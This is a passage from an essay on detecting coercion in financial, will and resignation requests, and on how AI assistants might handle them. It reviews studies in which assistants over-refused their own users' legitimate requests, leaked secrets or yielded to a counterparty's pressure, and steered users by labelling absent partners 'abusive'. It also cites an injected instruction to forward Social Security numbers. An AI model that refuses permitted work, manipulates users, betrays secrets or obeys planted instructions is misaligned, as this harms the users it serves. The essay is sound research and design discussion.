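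Screening tools can have a similar effect. In *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults*, Campbell and Lichtenberg (2019) gave a short test of financial decisions to 73 cognitively healthy people and 45 with cognitive impairment. The impaired group were more likely to score as high-risk. The scores may well measure risk accurately, but they don't show that anyone was exploiting the people tested. Rules can also count age against customers, as in FINRA's Rule 2165, which covers older or impaired customers.

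Some extra suspicion is reasonable when a person has a disability. USPSTF cites survey figures in which 46 in 1,000 people with disabilities had experienced violent crime, compared with 12 in 1,000 people without them. But a mistake can also do a disabled person more harm. Harries and colleagues note that when the suspected abuser is also the carer, an investigation may put the person's care at risk, even if the suspicion is unfounded. This greater harm raises *C*, and therefore the threshold for acting, so a bank may need the most evidence for the customers who attract the most suspicion.

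People with unconventional lives probably face a similar problem, though the evidence is thinner. Critics have faulted judges in will disputes for treating unusual gifts as suspicious, and banks also check for unusual activity. A woman who gives most of her income to a religious community, or who lets a new partner manage her money, may trigger the bank's checks repeatedly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the 10% false-alarm rate is an average of 5% for nine-tenths of customers and 55% for the remaining tenth, whose requests look odd. If coercion is equally common in both groups, a flagged request is coerced about 14% of the time in the first group but only 1.4% of the time in the second. The two checks are also no longer independent, because whatever looked odd the first time looks odd again. The share of twice-flagged requests that are coerced therefore falls from 39% to about 17%,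 which is too low to justify a refusal. About 93% of the uncoerced requests flagged twice come from the tenth of customers whose requests look odd.

A bank could reduce this burden by comparing customers with their own past behavior and by recording which customers it has already cleared. Next Avenue reports that BankSafe staff recorded suspicious people in customers' account notes so that other branches would know about them. The same notes could show that a customer sends her sister £500 every month and has explained why. But a controlling partner could get a payment approved once and then rely on that approval for years, so the bank would still need to ask again occasionally.

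## What AI assistants are told to do and what they can detect

A bank clerk who has doubts about a customer's request can take her into a private office and watch how she answers. An AI assistant that receives the same request usually has only her text to judge by. Its developer also instructs it on how far to defer to users, and two of the largest developers publish their instructions.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its assistant, Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a similar document for the models behind ChatGPT. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so the documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what the assistants do.

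### What the developers ask for

Askell and colleagues list five things for Claude to consider when someone asks for help: the person's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. The list does not include whether someone else is making the person ask. Claude should respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", and should give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If a woman asks for help transferring her savings, respect for her autonomy favors helping, because the savings are her own business, while concern for her wellbeing favors asking about the transfer.

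One of Anthropic's examples involves pressure from another person. A user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. The user clearly wants the code fixed, and a boss may normally insist that people do their jobs. A threat to fire an employee unless she gave up wages her boss owed her would be different, but the example includes nothing that would help Claude tell the two kinds of threat apart.

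Askell and colleagues also distinguish "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests count but who can't give Claude instructions. The woman's partner is a third party, so a message from him would carry no authority, but if he makes her type the message, his instruction carries hers. Banks face the same problem after the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Philipp*.

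OpenAI's rules on whose instructions to follow are more detailed, but they deal mainly with instructions planted in text. In one example, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should ask whether the user wants that. Whenever it is unclear where an instruction came from, the assistant should ask for confirmation before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

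That is the closest these rules come to putting an assistant on inquiry. It works for the pasted article because the user hadn't noticed the extra instruction. But a woman whose partner is dictating to her already knows what the message says and will confirm it if asked.

Other parts of the Model Spec may help her more. OpenAI wants models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, such as archiving emails instead of deleting them. They may push back politely on a request that seems to be against her interests, but should respect her final decision. They must keep to the task she has agreed to, even if going further seems best for her. If she describes a difficult situation with a peer, the assistant can suggest what to say, but it must never contact the peer on its own initiative. By the same rule, it couldn't quietly write to her sister about the transfer.

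The assistant also may not act as a whistleblower. OpenAI itself monitors conversations for breaches of its usage policies and, after human review, may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. A victim breaks no policy by describing a threat, so it is unclear how often this process would pick up her case. The limits on the assistant are probably right, because many callers to the American domestic violence hotline had avoided asking for help for fear that it would lead to a report.

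OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since the October 2025 edition. The changes summarized in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, and neither summary mentions users under pressure from other people. The December 2025 update tells the assistant to encourage at-risk teenagers to involve parents, guardians, other trusted adults or professionals. That is usually good advice, but parents would have been the wrong people to involve for a girl like SA, whose local authority feared that her family would marry her to a stranger.

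The two companies also differ over how much to leave to the assistant's judgment. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but Askell and colleagues accept that rules make sense when errors would have severe consequences, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Coerced transfers arguably meet all three conditions. For example, a coercive partner who learns that the assistant accepts a calm explanation will make sure the victim has one ready.

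The House of Lords chose a simple rule for banks for similar reasons. But Anthropic also has good reason to worry about rules. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when a user discussed emotions, it might start to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. Something similar happened to the solicitors Rowan interviewed, most of whom worked through the lender's checklist and did nothing more.

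### Choosing someone to call

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has had a feature that resembles the trusted contact at an American brokerage. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect that the user may be talking seriously about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, they send the contact a short message, without details of the chat, saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in.

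Only self-harm triggers OpenAI's contact-alert feature, so a user who wrote that her partner was threatening her over money wouldn't set it off. If OpenAI extended the feature to coercion, some of the design would carry over well. The user chooses the contact in advance, a person reviews what the system flags, and the message to the contact reveals little.

As with brokers' trusted contacts, though, the person she named may be the one she is afraid of. Even now, a controlling partner who is her contact would learn that she had talked about harming herself and could use that against her. A partner who knows her password could also remove a contact he didn't like. Employees may not have the feature, since it works only on personal accounts, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

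### When the assistant is the influence

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how assistants affect people's control over their own decisions, and it focuses mostly on the assistants themselves. It analyzes 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used software that rates and summarizes conversations without showing them to a person.

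Researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to the assistant, or let it make a personal decision for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle or health.

These ratings don't measure how many users were under pressure from someone else. Sharma and colleagues recognize that coercion can make a person act against her own values, but their three main measures concern what a conversation with the assistant might do to her. They also found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, or roughly 5,000 of the 1.5 million. A woman under her partner's control might well be among them, but so might someone who was grieving or ill. The researchers could analyze only one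 conversation at a time, so they would have missed control that built up over months.

The study is still relevant to coerced users because it shows how an assistant that tries to protect someone can go wrong. In some conversations, Claude called people in users' lives "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they wanted. Some of those people may have been abusive, but Claude had heard only one side, and neither Claude nor the researchers could check.

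Claude also wrote complete messages for users to send to partners, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait. Some users sent the messages and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A person who trusts an assistant enough to send whatever it writes is in much the same position as Miss Allcard was in her sisterhood. An assistant that helps a woman escape her partner's influence could end up influencing her in a similar way.

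User feedback won't necessarily correct this. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A developer that trains its assistant to win approval may therefore teach it to take the user's side against an absent partner. The share of such conversations in the feedback data seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started leaving feedback.

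### When someone presses the assistant

Assistants increasingly deal with other people on a user's behalf, such as by haggling over a bill, so researchers have begun to test whether such an agent stays loyal to its user when the other side applies pressure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents 75 test scenarios. In one, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and has been told not to reveal that the owner would take $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price, then offers $11,500 in cash and says it's now or never.

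The agent could fail by giving away a secret, giving in, or refusing a legitimate request from its owner, such as a summary of her own notes. Of the 13 models, nine failed in less than a fifth of the runs and three failed in more than half. Those three failed because they refused their own users' reasonable requests, in 67% of runs on the main set of scenarios, though they rarely gave away secrets. One of them, OpenAI's since-replaced GPT-5, failed in 93% of runs on fresh scenarios.

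Li and Shi then tried to improve the results with better instructions and further training. Changes that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals, and no version they tested did well on both. Similarly, the students whom Harries and colleagues trained to spot financial abuse caught more cases mainly by suspecting more people.

A larger set of tests shows that newer models can still fail. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 10,298 examples covering negotiation, complaints, financial advice and similar tasks. GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints to the other side in a rental negotiation. In financial-advice cases, it changed its recommendation because of invented endorsements and false urgency, even though it had information about how much ready cash the user needed. The California court in *Odorizzi* treated similar insistence on haste as a sign of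 undue influence on a person.

These failures look fixable, since training against a simulated opponent cut leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in small models. But Huang and colleagues assume that the user is legitimate and that the opponent knows nothing about her private affairs. A controlling partner probably already knows the user's budget, and he instructs the agent through her.

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to the woman's situation, because some of the pressure is on the human user. Nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, worked for a fictional auditor named Jordan Lee. Each model estimated what a company should record for an item such as unpaid customer debts. The documents supported only half of management's explanation for a low figure, so the correct answer was in the middle. Lee's boss, a colleague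 or the client's finance chief then objected to the estimate without offering evidence. In some versions the boss added that Lee had a good chance of promotion, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening.

Across 6,480 trials, no model gave in significantly when the client wanted a lower figure, but two lowered it for Lee's boss. When models changed the figure, they mostly made it more cautious and did so for someone inside the firm. The hints about Lee's career made them less likely to give in. Most models referred the matter to someone more senior. Nearly all did so when the client made the offer, but only some when the boss did.

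These encouraging results suggest that older findings about AI models giving in to pressure are out of date. Wang cites a test in which advanced models accepted an authoritative false claim at most 11% of the time, compared with 80% for an older model. But the models in the audit had help that an assistant in a family dispute wouldn't have. Each message stated who had sent it, professional standards defined what counted as evidence, and the firm had senior people to consult. If Lee had accepted the finance chief's hint and asked for a lower figure without mentioning the hint, the model would have seen only a user changing their mind.

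### When the user describes the abuse

An assistant's task is easier if the user tells it what is happening. In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) wrote 110 requests about relationships. They wrote half from the point of view of people who want to manipulate someone, for example by keeping them emotionally hooked or making an urgent demand for money sound reasonable. The other half are from the point of view of people on the receiving end, such as a user who asks what to do because they think someone is trying to isolate them. A good assistant should refuse the first group and help the second.

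The researchers tested a small model running on a local computer with no extra protection, with a general safety instruction, and with a filter designed for relationship abuse. Compared with the general instruction, the filter raised refusals of manipulators by 34 percentage points and protective answers to victims by 39. Another AI model judged the answers and found none that gave harmful help when the filter was on.

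The last result is weak evidence for the filter, because the judge that found nothing harmful afterwards also supplied the scores used to decide which answers to block and replace. The model was also far weaker than the leading assistants, which may do better without any filter.

A more basic limit of Tan and colleagues' test is that every request came from a manipulator or a victim. Without ordinary couples, the test can't show how often an assistant would see abuse where there is none. In the Claude conversations, the assistant may have made this mistake, but nobody knows how many of the people it called abusive actually were. The false-alarm rate matters more for an assistant than for most professionals, because an assistant handles so many conversations in which nothing is wrong.

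The two kinds of user can also ask for the same thing. Someone who wants a bank account that their partner can't see may be planning an escape or hiding money from a spouse. The researchers knew which role each request belonged to because they wrote the requests, but an assistant has only what the user tells it, and manipulators can describe themselves as victims.

### What reaches the assistant

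An assistant that gets one short message has less information about the user than almost any clerk would. It normally can't see her face or tell whether she is alone, although it might pick up another voice in a spoken conversation. It gets nothing from the partner unless she quotes him.

An assistant that has talked with a user for months may know more than the clerk. She might have mentioned in March that her partner checks her phone, in June that she had stopped seeing her sister, and in September that she wanted to move her savings. A bank would not know the first two facts. If the assistant also handles her email, it may come across threats he has sent. OpenAI wants its models to treat instructions in such material as information rather than orders, which is right here. If he demands the money by six o'clock, the assistant has good reason to worry about her and no reason to obey him.

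An assistant's knowledge of a user's history is incomplete. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may drop the earlier parts of a very long conversation without the user realizing it. The user may also have switched memory off, or used a different assistant for the relevant conversation. An assistant may therefore find nothing alarming because it can see very little of her history.

An assistant can also endanger a user by bringing up what it remembers from past conversations. If a woman asked about women's refuges last month and the assistant mentions it while her partner is reading the screen, it reveals to him that she is thinking of leaving.

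### Who else uses the account

A password identifies the account in use but doesn't show who is typing. If a man picks up his partner's unlocked phone and asks for the transfer himself, the assistant can't distinguish him from her. The problem is worse in applications that other companies build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI points out that the assistant in these applications can't even determine whether there is a user separate from the developer.

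Couples also share accounts. If he pays for the subscription and she borrows it, much of the assistant's memory may be about him. Comparing a request with the account's past behavior is a good precaution for a bank, but here it could make a transfer he has been planning for weeks look normal. He may also read the conversation later, and any warning the assistant gave her may reveal that she confided in it.

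A man using a woman's account can ask the assistant to list everything "I" have discussed this month. OpenAI tells its models not to reveal private information about people, but that doesn't protect her if the assistant thinks she is the one asking.

At work, the employer may control the assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI both let businesses that deploy their models give the models instructions. OpenAI ranks those instructions above the user's but below its own fixed rules, and notes that users may not see what the business has written. Suppose a company is pressuring an employee to resign, and she asks its assistant to help her write the letter. The company could have told the assistant to help only with drafting and not to suggest outside advice. Unless one of the developer's own rules forbids this, the assistant would put the company's instructions ahead of hers.

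In one harmless example, OpenAI asks its models to consider who might be listening. If someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the assistant should avoid a flat no, because the user may be a parent with a child beside them. An adult who wanted a straight answer loses little. But an assistant that wrote every answer about money or relationships as though a controlling partner were reading it would be much less useful to everyone who isn't being watched, including victims who are alone and need plain advice.

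### The user who says nothing

None of these studies tests a user who hides being under pressure. Li and Shi, Huang and colleagues, and Wang made the pressure visible to the model in messages or other material from outsiders. Tan and colleagues had victims describe it. The woman who asks for help moving her savings and says she is happy to do it gives the model neither kind of evidence.

Better models will help her only if something in her messages differs from what a willing customer would write. In the earlier illustration, 1 request in 100 was coerced and a check flagged 10% of free requests. If her partner has coached her so well that her messages match a willing customer's, the check will flag only 10% of coerced requests too. Then 1% of flagged requests are coerced, the same share as among all requests, so a flag doesn't help the assistant identify coercion.

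Few people are coached that well, and an assistant with months of her messages might notice a change in how she writes or what she wants. Nobody has shown how often the assistant would be right. Researchers could start by having volunteers make the same requests, some freely and some following a hidden script from a controlling partner, and counting how many scripted requests an assistant detects and how many willing users it wrongly suspects. Volunteers aren't afraid, though, so their messages may differ from those of real victims. Conversations that survivors chose to share would be more realistic, but would come only from people who were able to recognize the abuse and talk about it.

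## A procedure for an AI assistant, worked through on three requests

If a controlling partner has coached a woman well, an AI assistant probably won't notice. A procedure for assistants should therefore help even when the assistant detects nothing, as the precautions for wives' guarantees are meant to. How much the procedure should require depends on which person in the earlier cases an assistant most resembles.

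### Lender, agent or solicitor

English law places nearly opposite duties on banks. A lender must take precautions before relying on a wife's guarantee, but a bank making a payment for a customer acts as the customer's agent and must promptly carry out a clear instruction.

An assistant is rarely in the lender's position, because drafting a woman's transfer gives it no right against her. The exception is an assistant that a lender uses to sign customers up for guarantees. The lender is then relying on the customers' consent and should take the same precautions as if a clerk had signed them up.

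An assistant with access to her bank account looks more like an agent. The UK Supreme Court said in *Philipp* that an agent who receives an obviously ambiguous instruction may have to ask what it means, if there is time. In a case from the 1920s, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid it. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have checked with him. The House of Lords disagreed on the facts but didn't question the duty. A bank may also have to make inquiries if it has reason to think the customer lacks capacity. Neither duty helps a woman with capacity who gives a clear instruction out of fear.

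But the agent's strict duty comes from a contract, and contracts can differ. Lord Leggatt noted that a bank and its customer could agree that the bank won't make a payment if it reasonably believes someone has tricked the customer into it. A developer could offer users a similar term. An assistant that refuses or pauses intrudes on the user less than a bank would, and also protects her less, because she can usually open her banking app and make the payment herself.

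When she asks what a transfer would mean for her, or wants help with a will, the assistant is closer to a solicitor, who explains the consequences and leaves the decision to her. How much a solicitor must explain depends mainly on what the client hired him to do, and someone who asks the assistant to correct the spelling in a letter hasn't asked for advice about her marriage.

The assistant can have both roles in one conversation. She asks what will happen to the money, and a minute later tells the assistant to send it. The assistant should explain the transfer as a solicitor would before making it as an agent would.

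These are only analogies. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that fiduciary duty, the duty to act in another person's interests, doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe such a duty to many of their users. On Lange's account, the duty arises when a developer designs an assistant to seem to be acting for the user, and the user reasonably relies on it. Control over someone's interests isn't enough, since employers have that over employees without owing them this duty. By this test, the developer of a general-purpose assistant owes the duty to a user once she has used it for months, customized it and told it a good deal about herself.

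Loyalty to the user doesn't settle what to do about a coerced request. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training agents to be loyal to the person they act for unless that means breaking the law, and warns that a developer's idea of harmlessness can interfere with this loyalty. An assistant that delayed a lawful transfer for the woman's own good might therefore be disloyal, but if it made the transfer as she asked, it might be serving her partner.

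### Five steps

The procedure below is a new proposal that nobody has adopted or tested. It is based on the rules for lenders and solicitors and on what an assistant can realistically do.

1. **Trigger.** Start the procedure when a request would be hard to reverse and would either give someone else control over much of what a person owns or end something she depends on, such as her job. The assistant doesn't need to suspect anybody.
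2. **Explanation.** Tell her in plain language what will happen, what she won't be able to undo, and that the decision is hers. Everyone who makes this kind of request gets much the same explanation, and it doesn't mention abuse.
3. **Open question.** Ask what she wants to achieve. Don't ask whether someone is forcing her.
4. **Safer version.** Offer a smaller, slower or more reversible way to achieve it, which she is free to turn down.
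5. **Decision.** Do what she decides. Refuse only if someone is glaringly wronging her and a refusal is unlikely to leave her worse off.

In the earlier illustration of action thresholds, a light precaution, such as an explanation, was worth giving to everyone, and a bank could impose a delay once the chance of coercion passed about 5%. But if four out of five coerced users would respond to the assistant's delay by making the payment in their banking app, the delay prevents 4 units of harm on average instead of 20, and the threshold rises to 20%. A flagged request has only a 7.5% chance of being coerced, so the assistant should offer a delay rather than impose one.

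Some users will find even the explanation patronizing. But it doesn't require the user to reveal anything, and she can ignore the open question. An assistant should also stop explaining once she says she understands, because a user who sees the same warning every month will stop reading it.

Refusing for her own good is much harder to justify. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe a man who is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. His friend pulls him off. They think the friend may do this because four conditions hold:

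- The friend knows what he would choose if he were paying attention.
- He is missing a fact that would change his mind.
- There is no time to tell him.
- The interference is small compared with the mistake.

An assistant will rarely meet the third condition, because it can nearly always tell the user what she is missing. A woman acting under a threat usually doesn't meet the second, since she knows what she is doing. Because these conditions deal with mistakes, they rule out most refusals based on the assistant's view that a transfer is unwise, while still allowing it to help someone escape a threat.

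Users could also agree to a delay in advance. London and Heidari suggest that an older person might, "in a cool hour", set up software that disconnects scam calls. Someone could also tell her assistant to hold any transfer above £1,000 for a day. The hold would then be her own instruction, which answers the worry about disloyalty. Cancelling the hold should also take a day, because a partner with access to her account could otherwise cancel it immediately.

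### Privacy and rehearsed answers

A solicitor can ask the husband to leave the room, but an assistant can't. Giving everyone a similar explanation gives her some protection, because a partner who reads it learns only that she asked for a large transfer. A message about domestic abuse would tell him that the assistant suspected him, and he might think she had complained. The assistant should mention abuse services if she raises the subject, preferably after asking whether it is safe to talk there.

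It should also be careful about what it saves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, includes the concern that other people with access to protective monitoring data could repurpose it. The workshop wasn't about abusive partners, but the concern applies to them. A saved note that a user may be under coercion could help the assistant in later conversations, but an abusive partner who reads it could hurt her before then. On a consumer account that someone else may be able to open, the safer default is to save no such note, even though the assistant may then miss a pattern that builds up over time.

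Coached answers are a serious problem for any test that approves a request whenever the person gives a good answer. In this procedure, the assistant uses the answer to the open question mainly to find a safer version to offer. A woman coached to say that the money is for a house will still hear that she could pay the seller's solicitor directly. But her partner can also learn the procedure and tell her to refuse every alternative. The procedure will probably help most when people have been misled or rushed, and least when they are frightened and watched.

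### Whether lost options could be the trigger

The trigger in the first step is a matter of judgment, and an engineer might prefer a number. One candidate is empowerment, the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that when every action has a certain effect, this equals the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates the proof. Her actions fully determine the outcome, so chance adds no noise. She conveys the most information if she picks one way of reaching each outcome and chooses among them at random with equal odds. With *n* reachable outcomes, that gives

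empowerment = log₂ *n* bits.

Suppose a woman's savings let her bring about eight distinct outcomes over the next few months, including renting a flat of her own. After the transfer, she could bring about only two. Her empowerment would fall by 2 bits, from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 2 = 1. An assistant could start the procedure whenever a request would reduce the person's empowerment by more than, say, 1 bit.

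A count of lost options would flag many of the transactions that worry judges, because someone who gives away nearly everything she owns also loses most of her options. But it would also flag many ordinary choices. A mother who gives her daughter the deposit for a flat can no longer spend that money on herself. People who marry give up some of their freedom to move away or spend as they like, and a son who leaves his job to look after his father gives up most of his week. The House of Lords avoided this problem by asking whether the relationship, which a count of lost options leaves out, explains the transaction.

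London and Heidari also allow that an acceptable interaction may reduce a person's options, subject to two minimum conditions. She must still be able to live above a basic threshold in matters such as health, bodily integrity and control over her surroundings. She must also still have options that are, by her own considered values, at least as good as each of the best lives open to her before. A mother who has enough left to live on and wanted above all to help her daughter would meet both conditions. But an assistant would have to know what she values most to apply the second, and London and Heidari say they don't currently intend anyone to automate their framework.

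The count also depends on facts an assistant doesn't have. If the woman's partner will return the money whenever she asks, she can still reach all eight outcomes, so the transfer doesn't lower the count. If he will always refuse, it lowers the count by 2 bits. To calculate the count, the assistant would need to know already how he treats her, which is what the count is supposed to help it find out.

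Coercion makes this worse. London and Heidari define it as using force, or threatening to make someone worse off, to get her to choose from a restricted set of options, when the coercer has no independent right to restrict them. By that definition, the woman's partner restricts her options when he or she makes the threat, before the woman opens the chat. If refusing would put her in hospital, sending the money may even leave her with more options than keeping it. An assistant that accurately assessed her position after the threat could therefore see no reason for concern.

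Some options are also worth far more than others. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a robot can give a person one of two sets of controls for three moves. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of her four possible goals. She can flip one switch or none at each move, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. The second lets her reach whichever of the four goals she wants, but allows only 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized her empowerment, measured this way, would give her the useless switches. Similarly, a partner who took a woman's savings and gave her a card for small purchases in hundreds of shops might appear to have empowered her by the same measure.

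A better measure, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham, is based on how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if she tried. Someone has to write the list, so this measure isn't an automatic trigger either. But it suggests what the explanation should contain. It is useless to tell a woman that she has lost 2 bits, but she might change her mind if told that she couldn't pay a deposit on a flat without her partner's agreement.

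### Savings moved to a partner's account

Suppose a woman asks an assistant with access to her bank account to move all her savings, £24,000, into an account in her partner's name. The request triggers the procedure. The assistant explains that the bank will take instructions about the money only from him, and that if they disagree later, she may have to go to court to get it back. It adds that the decision is hers and asks what the money is for.

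She says they are buying a house and he is handling the paperwork. That is a good reason to move money, but it doesn't require moving it to him. The assistant suggests keeping the savings where they are until the deposit is due, then paying the solicitor handling the purchase. It also suggests a joint account that needs both of them to approve a withdrawal. If she prefers the original plan, the assistant makes the transfer.

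If she is acting freely, she has lost about a minute. If her partner has lied to her about how house purchases work, she now knows enough to question him. If she is afraid of him, she may be able to tell him that the assistant recommended paying the solicitor directly, which is true and doesn't accuse him of anything. The procedure fails if he is standing behind her and telling her to ignore the suggestion.

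If one fact changes, and she writes that he will beat her unless the money is in his account tonight, the assistant should drop the standard explanation of joint accounts, which she doesn't need. It should ask whether she can talk safely, tell her how to reach the police and a domestic abuse service, and ask what she wants to happen given the threat. It can also tell her that her bank may be able to hold the payment, though British banks' power to do so might not cover threats.

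She may want a reason not to send the money. If so, the assistant can decline, and she can truthfully tell her partner that it refused. But she may judge that sending the money is the only way to get through the night safely. If neither she nor the assistant can find a safer option that she would accept, the assistant may send it. This request shows the clearest evidence of coercion of the three, but that doesn't automatically mean the assistant should refuse. The coercion makes her own judgment of the danger more important, because she knows her partner and the assistant doesn't.

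### A will typed by the favored child

An 84-year-old man has three children, and his current will treats them equally. His daughter uses her own account to tell the assistant that he is sitting next to her and wants to leave her the house. She asks the assistant to redraft the will.

The father can change his will again tomorrow, so a count of lost options would put his loss at 0 bits and would not flag this request. The new will becomes irreversible only if he dies or loses capacity, which is a real possibility at 84. The plain-language trigger does flag the request, as long as the assistant treats the father as the person making the decision.

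The more basic difficulty is that the assistant is hearing from the daughter, not her father. In *Philipp*, the UK Supreme Court discussed Lord Terrington, an attorney with authority to draw cheques on Sir Harold Reckitt's account. He wrote a series of cheques to himself and paid them into his own bank. The House of Lords held in 1932 that the bank had been negligent because it should have asked whether he was allowed to do this. Authority to act for someone doesn't normally include authority to take his property for yourself. The daughter may only be typing for a father who can't see the screen, but she shouldn't be the only source for a wish that benefits her.

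An assistant that helps one person may disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help a user move around a small grid shared with a bystander. The trained assistants left the bystander less empowered than an assistant acting at random did in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The worst results came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. These assistants froze the bystander repeatedly. The researchers think the assistants did this because they treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the goal.

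These were 5 × 5 grids, so the percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm elderly parents. But the mechanism is worrying here, because if the assistant takes its task to be finishing the will the daughter wants, her father's hesitation is an obstacle to that task.

Yang and colleagues also tried training an assistant to increase the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the assistant had previously harmed the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. The daughter may similarly get less convenient service if the assistant looks after her father's interests, which seems fair because the will is his.

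The assistant should therefore address its explanation to him, in a form he can read or hear. It can say that the new will would leave the house to one child, that he can change it for as long as he has capacity, and that a solicitor can see him alone. It should also ask him what he wants the change to achieve. His daughter will type the answer, so it is weak evidence of his wishes, but he may at least hear the question.

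The safer version is a note to take to a solicitor, setting out what he says he wants. It saves the family some work and leads to a meeting where he can speak without his daughter present. If they insist on a full draft, the assistant can write one, since an unsigned draft has no legal effect. The risk is that he will sign it at home with two neighbors as witnesses. That is legal, and he may have excellent reasons for choosing her, but a draft that looks finished makes it easier to skip the private meeting. The assistant should explain why the meeting also protects the daughter. Rita Rea kept her mother's house largely because a solicitor and a doctor had each heard her mother's wishes in private.

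Suppose instead that the father is in hospital and may die tonight. A slower version would then amount to a refusal, and if the wish is real, he may not get another chance to carry it out. The danger of pressure is also greater, because he is weak and everyone is in a hurry. The assistant should prepare the draft immediately and urge the daughter to find someone with nothing to gain who can speak to him alone before he signs. An on-call solicitor would be best, but a nurse or chaplain might agree to do it if the hospital allows it. If nobody is available, the family will have to decide whether to go ahead, and a court may have to judge the result with very little evidence.

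### A resignation wanted by five o'clock

An employee has just left a meeting with two managers. She asks an assistant on her own phone for a letter resigning with immediate effect and says the managers want it by five. Resigning ends her income and may be hard to reverse, which is enough to meet the procedure's trigger. The assistant doesn't need to recognize that the haste and the two-against-one meeting are among the signs of undue influence in *Odorizzi*.

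Counting the options she loses would again be a poor guide, because the result would depend on how far ahead the assistant looked. She gives up whatever the job made possible, but she becomes free to work elsewhere, and someone leaving a miserable workplace may gain more than she loses.

Employment law varies so much that the explanation has to be cautious. The assistant can say that she may lose pay, benefits or a legal claim by resigning without notice, that she should check her contract, and that a union or an employment lawyer could advise her. It can also ask an open question, such as what the managers said would happen if she didn't resign today. If she says she has been planning to leave for months and they have agreed to let her skip her notice, the assistant should write the letter. Or she may say they threatened to dismiss her and told her there was no time to get advice.

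In the second case, the assistant can offer a different message to send by five: "I'd like to consider this overnight and will reply by noon tomorrow." This is probably the most useful thing it does in any of the three examples, because someone shaking with anger finds it hard to write a polite request for time, and the assistant can do it in seconds. It can also draft the resignation, so she has both in front of her. If the managers refuse to wait, she learns something about the deal they are offering. If she still wants to resign, the decision is hers.

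It also matters who supplies the assistant. She might instead ask the one on her work laptop, which the company has told to help with drafting and not to suggest outside advice. *AI Agents and the Law* points out that companies routinely give assistants instructions that users don't see, and these may conflict with the user's own. Lord Nicholls said that a solicitor must stop acting for a wife if there is a real risk that other interests will inhibit his advice to her. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* similarly says that a fiduciary should disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse to act.

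The work assistant should at least tell her that her employer provides it and that it can't advise her on whether to resign. It can still type the letter. The company pays for the tool and is entitled to limit what it does, but not to let an employee think she has received advice when she hasn't. The employer is unlikely to volunteer the warning, so the developer would have to require it and prevent customers from switching it off.

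### One habit repeated across millions of users

A bank clerk who is too suspicious of gifts to churches will annoy the customers of one branch. A widely used assistant with the same habit will annoy religious donors wherever it is used, and asking a second copy of the same model won't provide an independent opinion. Mistakes also spread when the assistant is too trusting, because a controlling partner who finds a story that satisfies it can post that story online for others to use.

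This matters more for refusals than for explanations. Suppose a million people a year make requests that meet the trigger, 1% of them under coercion, and the assistant refuses whenever a check raises a flag. With the earlier illustrative error rates, it would refuse 8,000 coerced users and 99,000 who were acting freely. If it instead gave all million a 30-second explanation, the 990,000 users acting freely would together spend about 8,250 hours reading it. But none of them would lose a house purchase because of the explanation, as they could after a refusal. Giving each of the million three hours with a solicitor would take three million hours, plus the solicitors' fees.

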